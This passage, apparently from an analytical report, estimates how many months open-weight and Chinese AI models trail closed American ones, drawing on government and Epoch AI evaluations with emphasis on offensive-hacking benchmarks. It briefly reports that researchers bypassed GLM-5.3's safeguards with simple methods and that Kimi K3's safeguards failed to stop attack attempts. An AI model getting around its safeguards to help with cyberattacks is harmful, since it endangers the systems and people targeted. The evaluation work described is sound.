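A critic could also say that CAISI picked tests that suit American models. CAISI says it committed to its benchmarks in advance and did not select any based on results, which rules out dropping a test because V4 Pro did well on it. But CAISI had known since 2025 that DeepSeek's models were weakest in software and hacking, which made up two of the five subjects. A government has good reasons to care about both, so the choice is defensible, but another equally reasonable choice would have given a shorter lag.

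The tests seem to have been fair to the Chinese models. CAISI downloads the weights and runs them on servers it rents, which avoids the faults of outside hosting companies. It reproduced DeepSeek's score for V4 Pro on GPQA Diamond, and Zhipu's scores for GLM-5.2 on GPQA Diamond and a mathematics competition. It also used a prompt from Zhipu when testing GLM-5.2 on mathematics, because scores were 5–10% lower without it.

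Matching a developer's score on short questions doesn't prove that everything works in long tasks, though, where V4 Pro fell furthest behind. CAISI runs all models with the same simple agent software and limits how much text they can process. It acknowledges that its SWE-Bench Verified scores tend to be lower than other evaluators', probably because of such choices. The limits also apply to American models, but they lower scores more for models that need more text to reach an answer.

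Readers also have reason to be suspicious because the US government is evaluating its own country's rivals. When CAISI released its 2025 report, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that it showed "that American AI dominates". But CAISI has also published findings that favour Chinese models. In 2026 it found that V4 Pro was cheaper than the comparable American model on five of seven tests. It also reported that none of the publicly known attacks it tried could hijack GLM-5.2 when the model worked as an agent.

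American politicians don't always benefit from making Chinese models look weak, either. In a joint report with the House's select committee on China, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) argued for action against Chinese models by stressing how good they had become. It warned that the assumption of a safe six-month lead "no longer holds" in areas such as hacking.

### China against America, open against closed

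CAISI measures the gap between American and Chinese models. This is the same as the gap between closed and open-weight models only if the best closed model is American and the best open-weight model is Chinese.

In 2025, the gap between Chinese and US models mostly matched the gap between open-weight and closed ones, but not on every test. On Cybench, a hacking test, GPT-5 led with 73.5%, while OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss scored 49.5% and China's Kimi K2 Thinking scored 40.0%. China was therefore 33.5 points behind the United States, but open-weight models were only 24 points behind closed ones. Kimi K2 Thinking beat gpt-oss on the other seven tests in CAISI's table, so the two gaps differed only on Cybench. The difference was larger before July 2024, when Meta had the best open-weight models and, as Ihle's team found, Chinese ones trailed by notably longer.

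By 2026 the two gaps had become hard to tell apart. The House Homeland Security Committee concluded that the United States had no competitive open-weight alternative at the price and performance the market wanted. Even Amazon's Ergo, released in December, was about three months behind the best Chinese model.

The lag of open-weight models and the lag of Chinese models could diverge again. The committee mentions reports that the Chinese government has considered restricting foreign access to the country's most advanced models. If Chinese developers stopped publishing the weights of their best models, China could catch up with the United States while open-weight models fell further behind. A very good American open-weight model would shorten the open-weight lag without bringing China any closer to the United States.

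### Why V4 Pro can be two months behind or eight

CAISI's own results support both figures, depending on the tests. Judged only on mathematics and science, V4 Pro appears to match Opus 4.6, which was less than three months older. That gap is close to DeepSeek's account and to the 2.2 months on the Artificial Analysis index. On PortBench, ARC-AGI-2 and the hacking puzzles, V4 Pro scored 14 to 17 points below Opus 4.6, so the lag on those tests must be longer. CAISI combined both groups of tests, and the second group lowered V4 Pro's overall score to about the level of GPT-5.

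The two-month figure is probably too low as a measure of overall ability. DeepSeek could choose which results to publish, and several of the tests on which V4 Pro looks best are close to saturation, so they could hardly have shown a long lag. The eight-month figure may be too high, because V4 Pro beat GPT-5 on every test for which CAISI published both scores. Ihle estimated a lag of about five months on ARC-AGI-2, and the Artificial Analysis speaker's comparison implied four and a half to five months.

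A reasonable single estimate of V4 Pro's lag is therefore about five months. Users would barely notice a lag in competition mathematics, but it is likely to be closer to CAISI's eight months when the model has to rewrite whole programs unaided.

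## Lag in cybersecurity and other particular skills

Governments worry most about the lag in hacking, because attackers can strip the safeguards from an open-weight model. Several groups have therefore measured hacking separately from general ability. On 16 October 2026, Lee and Barry reported in *Open-weight models trail closed models in cyber capabilities by 6–7 months* that the best open-weight model on Epoch AI's cyber index, Zhipu's GLM-5.3, matched the level closed models had reached six to seven months earlier.

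### Epoch's cyber index

The cyber index works like the ECI but uses only security tests. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) lists about fifteen, including hacking puzzles, simulated company networks, and collections of real software flaws that a model has to exploit. Only one test is explicitly about defence. Epoch found no unsaturated test of how well models discover flaws in source code, so the index mostly measures how well they exploit known flaws.

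Epoch collected the results from public leaderboards, research papers and companies' safety reports, and read some off published charts. It also corrected for tasks that no model could solve, for example by treating 65% as full marks on one test.

| Model | Date | Cyber index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 157 |
| **GLM-5.3 (open-weight)** | by August 2026 | 160 |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 162 |
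| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 165 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra | by October 2026 | 171 |

Epoch AI warns that some scores are based on only a few tests. This probably affects open-weight models more, because the results for three of the tests come from OpenAI's reports on its own models. The uncertainty is large even for Mythos Preview, a much-tested closed model. Epoch estimated that it was seven months ahead of the previous trend, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months.

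The lag is less uncertain than the scores, though. Closed models went from 157 to 165 in little more than a month, so GLM-5.3 would be six to seven months behind with any score in that range. If its true score were above 165, it would be compared with closed models from June or later, and the lag would fall to about four months or less.

The choice of end date matters more. Epoch counted back from October, but Cloutier and colleagues were already writing about GLM-5.3 on 21 August. If people could download it by then, its lag at release was only about four to five months. Most of the other single-model figures in earlier sections are lags at release, so Epoch's six to seven months looks long beside them partly because it uses a later end date.

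AISI found something similar in its own tests in the summer. GLM-5.2 performed like Opus 4.6 on 70 short hacking tasks, a lag of four months. On simulated networks, where a model has to carry out a long attack from start to finish, it got only as far as Opus 4.5, a lag of almost seven months. DeepSeek V4 Pro was five months behind on the short tasks, and on the main simulated network it did worse than a closed model seven months older. AISI had measured lags of six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025, so the lag in hacking has probably shrunk since then.

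AISI considers the results on simulated networks weaker evidence than those on short tasks, because it has far fewer networks than tasks. It also can't tell whether a model that gets stuck lacks hacking skill or has trouble keeping to a long plan.

### Kimi K3 and the hardest level

In July 2026, UK AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3 a week after Moonshot announced it. They compared it with the strongest American closed models, whose safeguards they had switched off.

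| Test | Kimi K3 | Strongest American models |
|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench, average score | 32% | 76% |
| ExploitBench, tasks with the most serious outcome | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average |
| Simulated network attack, average step reached | 17 of 32 | 28.5 of 32 |
| Simulated network attack, complete runs | 1 of 10 | 6 or 7 of 10 for the two best |

Kimi K3 did better than GLM-5.2, which scored 24% on ExploitBench and reached step 11 on average. But Kimi K3 never reached the most serious outcome, which the best closed models reached about half the time.

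ExploitBench gives partial credit, so an average score can hide the fact that a model completed no tasks. A model that gets a third of the way through every task scores 33% and finishes none of them. Zero successes in 41 tasks rules out a success rate close to that of the closed models, but it doesn't prove that a model is incapable. A model with a 7% chance on each task would still fail all 41 about one time in twenty.

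Long tasks also exaggerate small differences between models because the chance of failure accumulates with each step. Suppose all 32 steps of the network attack are equally hard and a run ends at the first failure. A model that succeeds at each step 96% of the time will complete an average of 17.5 steps and finish 27% of its runs. A model that succeeds 99.3% of the time will average 28.6 steps and finish 80% of its runs. These averages are close to the real ones, so a difference of about three percentage points per step could produce most of the gap. The real models finished fewer runs than this calculation predicts, probably because some steps are much harder than others.

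The gap in months is also smaller than it looks from the scores. Kimi K3 beat GLM-5.2, which was about level with closed models from February, but trailed GPT-5.5, which came out in April and scored 41% on ExploitBench in CAISI's measurement. Kimi K3 was therefore roughly three to five months behind when Moonshot announced it. Much of the difference in scores is due to the closed models' large advance in the spring and early summer.

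The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation could explain why Kimi K3 did so much better on general tests than on hacking tests. Anthropic's filters block requests for advanced hacking help, so a model trained on Claude's answers would get few good examples of it. This is possible, but Lambert doubts that Kimi K3 was trained on answers from Anthropic's Fable 5. Zhipu's GLM-5.3 also made large gains in hacking a few weeks later, so if missing examples were an obstacle, Zhipu overcame it.

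UK AISI and CAISI gave Kimi K3's overall hacking score a wider margin of error than other models' scores because it was based on ExploitBench alone. With 41 tasks scored as passed or failed, chance could move a result of 32% up or down by about 14 percentage points. That is roughly 120 points on CAISI's scale, or a little over two months of progress at the pace of American models between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The margin on V4 Pro's overall score, which was based on nine tests, was equivalent to only two weeks of progress. Partial credit reduces the error from chance, but all 41 tasks concern one part of one web browser, and adding more of the same kind would not show whether a model is much better or worse at the rest of hacking.

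In Zhipu's own results for GLM-5.3, the lag behind Anthropic's Mythos 5 depends heavily on the test. According to eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*, GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on CyberGym, slightly ahead of Mythos 5 with 83.8%, but only 54.4% on ExploitBench, against 78.0% for Mythos 5. Epoch AI suspects that CyberGym is essentially saturated, so GLM-5.3's lead on it may not mean that the lag has vanished.

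Independent testers also place GLM-5.3 behind the leaders. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that the security firm Irregular tested the model on 13 simulated multi-stage attacks. GLM-5.3 completed three at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an openly available model.

### A lag that the developer chose

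When Moonshot introduced its next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, in October 2026, it said it had deliberately reduced the model's offensive hacking abilities (Baptista 2026, *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow*, Reuters). *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier 2026) calls this part of the company's launch post a "frank account" of how it measured the model's ability to write working attacks and reduced that ability before publishing the weights.

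Moonshot tried to reduce Kimi K3.1 Pro's hacking skills by removing cyberattack material from its training data. According to Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. The older Kimi K3 had scored 33%, so the new model was still far better at hacking.

The 9.5-point drop is larger than it seems because it came near the top of the scale, where it cut the odds of success from 9.5 to 4.3, a factor of 2.2. On CAISI's scale, that would be about 140 points, or two to three months of progress at the same American pace as before. This is a rough conversion from a single test, but it suggests that Moonshot lost the equivalent of a few months' progress in hacking while staying close to the frontier in coding. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* reports 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0,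 against 66.4% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 58.2% for GPT-6 Astra.

Leaving material out of training is probably more durable than teaching a model to refuse. To restore a missing skill, anyone with the weights would have to collect the data and train the model on it. That costs more than undoing refusal training, though a well-funded group could do it.

The measured lag in hacking depends on the best open-weight model, so it would grow only if every leading open-weight developer showed the same restraint as Moonshot. Zhipu, for example, left GLM-5.3 with strong hacking skills and relied on safeguards, which Fasano and colleagues bypassed in 64% to 100% of simulated tests with simple methods. Fasano's team works for Anthropic, which competes with Zhipu, but UK AISI and CAISI also found that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks.

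### Vision, long tasks and abstract reasoning

In September 2026, Epoch AI published a test of visual and spatial reasoning based on IKEA furniture. Models answer questions about 60 photos taken during three builds. The best score rose from 28% to 80% in ten months, and open-weight models were about seven months behind. At an average gain of about 5 points a month, that lag equals a gap of about 36 points. The test is small, though. If each photo counts as one question, chance could move a score of 80% by about 10 points, or two months of progress.

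The clearest comparison for long software tasks is an old one from METR's time horizon, on which R1 matched o1-preview within 4.3 months. Open-weight models may not have kept up that pace, because *How far behind are open models?* later found much longer lags on private benchmarks, including METR's tasks.

More recent coding tests have had mixed results. V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 were well behind closed models on PortBench, while Kimi K3.1 Pro almost tied with the best closed models on Terminal-Bench 4.0.

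In CAISI's run of ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, V4 Pro scored 33 points below GPT-5.5 but was only about five months behind, because closed models' scores had risen so quickly since November 2025.

| Skill | Test | Open-weight model | Closed model or models at that level | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking | Epoch's cyber index | GLM-5.3 (by August 2026) | GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 (March–April 2026) | 6–7 months in October, about 4–5 at release |
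| Hacking, short tasks | AISI's task suite | GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 4 months |
| Hacking, long attacks | AISI's simulated networks | GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | almost 7 months |
| Visual and spatial reasoning | Furniture assembly | best in September 2026 | best in about February 2026 | about 7 months |
| Long software tasks | METR time horizon | R1 (January 2025) | o1-preview (September 2024) | 4.3 months |
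| Abstract reasoning | ARC-AGI-2 | V4 Pro (April 2026) | best in November 2025 | about 5 months |
| Unusual machine-learning problems | WeirdML | none by August 2025 | o1-preview (September 2024) | more than 11 months |

### Skill, novelty and secrecy

The subject of a test seems to be a poor guide to how far open-weight models lag. CAISI estimated that GLM-5.2 was closer to the frontier in hacking than in overall ability, but hacking was one of V4 Pro's weakest subjects. If open-weight models had a general difficulty with hacking, it should have affected both. The skills a developer trains for probably matter more, as Moonshot showed by changing its training data.

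The lag varies with task length even within a single subject. AISI used the same models and approach in both of its hacking comparisons, and GLM-5.2's lag was almost three months longer on the long attacks than in the other comparison. Part of that difference may be chance, because there are so few simulated networks.

Test secrecy explains some of the rest, though probably less than the four-month difference that Ihle's team found between private and public tests. It can't explain why GLM-5.3 was level on CyberGym but far behind on ExploitBench, since outsiders can obtain both. Nor does it explain why R1 did well on METR's private tasks but badly on WeirdML's.

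Novelty fits those last two results better. METR's tasks are private, but many of them resemble ordinary software work, for which developers can easily build practice material, whereas WeirdML's problems are deliberately odd. Epoch AI's newest test, which gave six models 11 tasks from its own staff's work, such as designing graphics and building data tools, fits the same pattern. Epoch AI reports that open-weight models struggled even with the well-defined tasks. The furniture test is also unusual, and its lag is among the longest in the table. ARC-AGI-2 fits less well, because its puzzles are meant to be unfamiliar, yet V4 Pro was only about five months behind. By then, though, the test was a year old and developers had had time to practise on its public puzzles.

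Novelty, secrecy and task length together plausibly account for more of the variation than subject does. Nobody can separate these factors properly with these data, because the comparisons come from different dates and some tests, such as WeirdML, are both secret and novel.

This makes a forecast such as "open-weight models will be six months behind" hard to use, because it could be right on average and still be wrong by five months or more for an unfamiliar kind of work. For a dangerous skill, the level and reliability of a model's performance also matter. In early July 2026, a forecasting question on whether Kimi K3 would complete the 32-step network attack at least once in ten attempts would have resolved yes, but questions on whether it would do so in at least half of them, or reach the most serious outcome on ExploitBench, would have resolved no.

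Those answers also went out of date quickly. By late August Zhipu had GLM-5.3, which Fasano and colleagues found could build complete attacks on its own. A forecast that open-weight models were a year away from this, based on Kimi K3's zero out of 41, would have been wrong within about two months.
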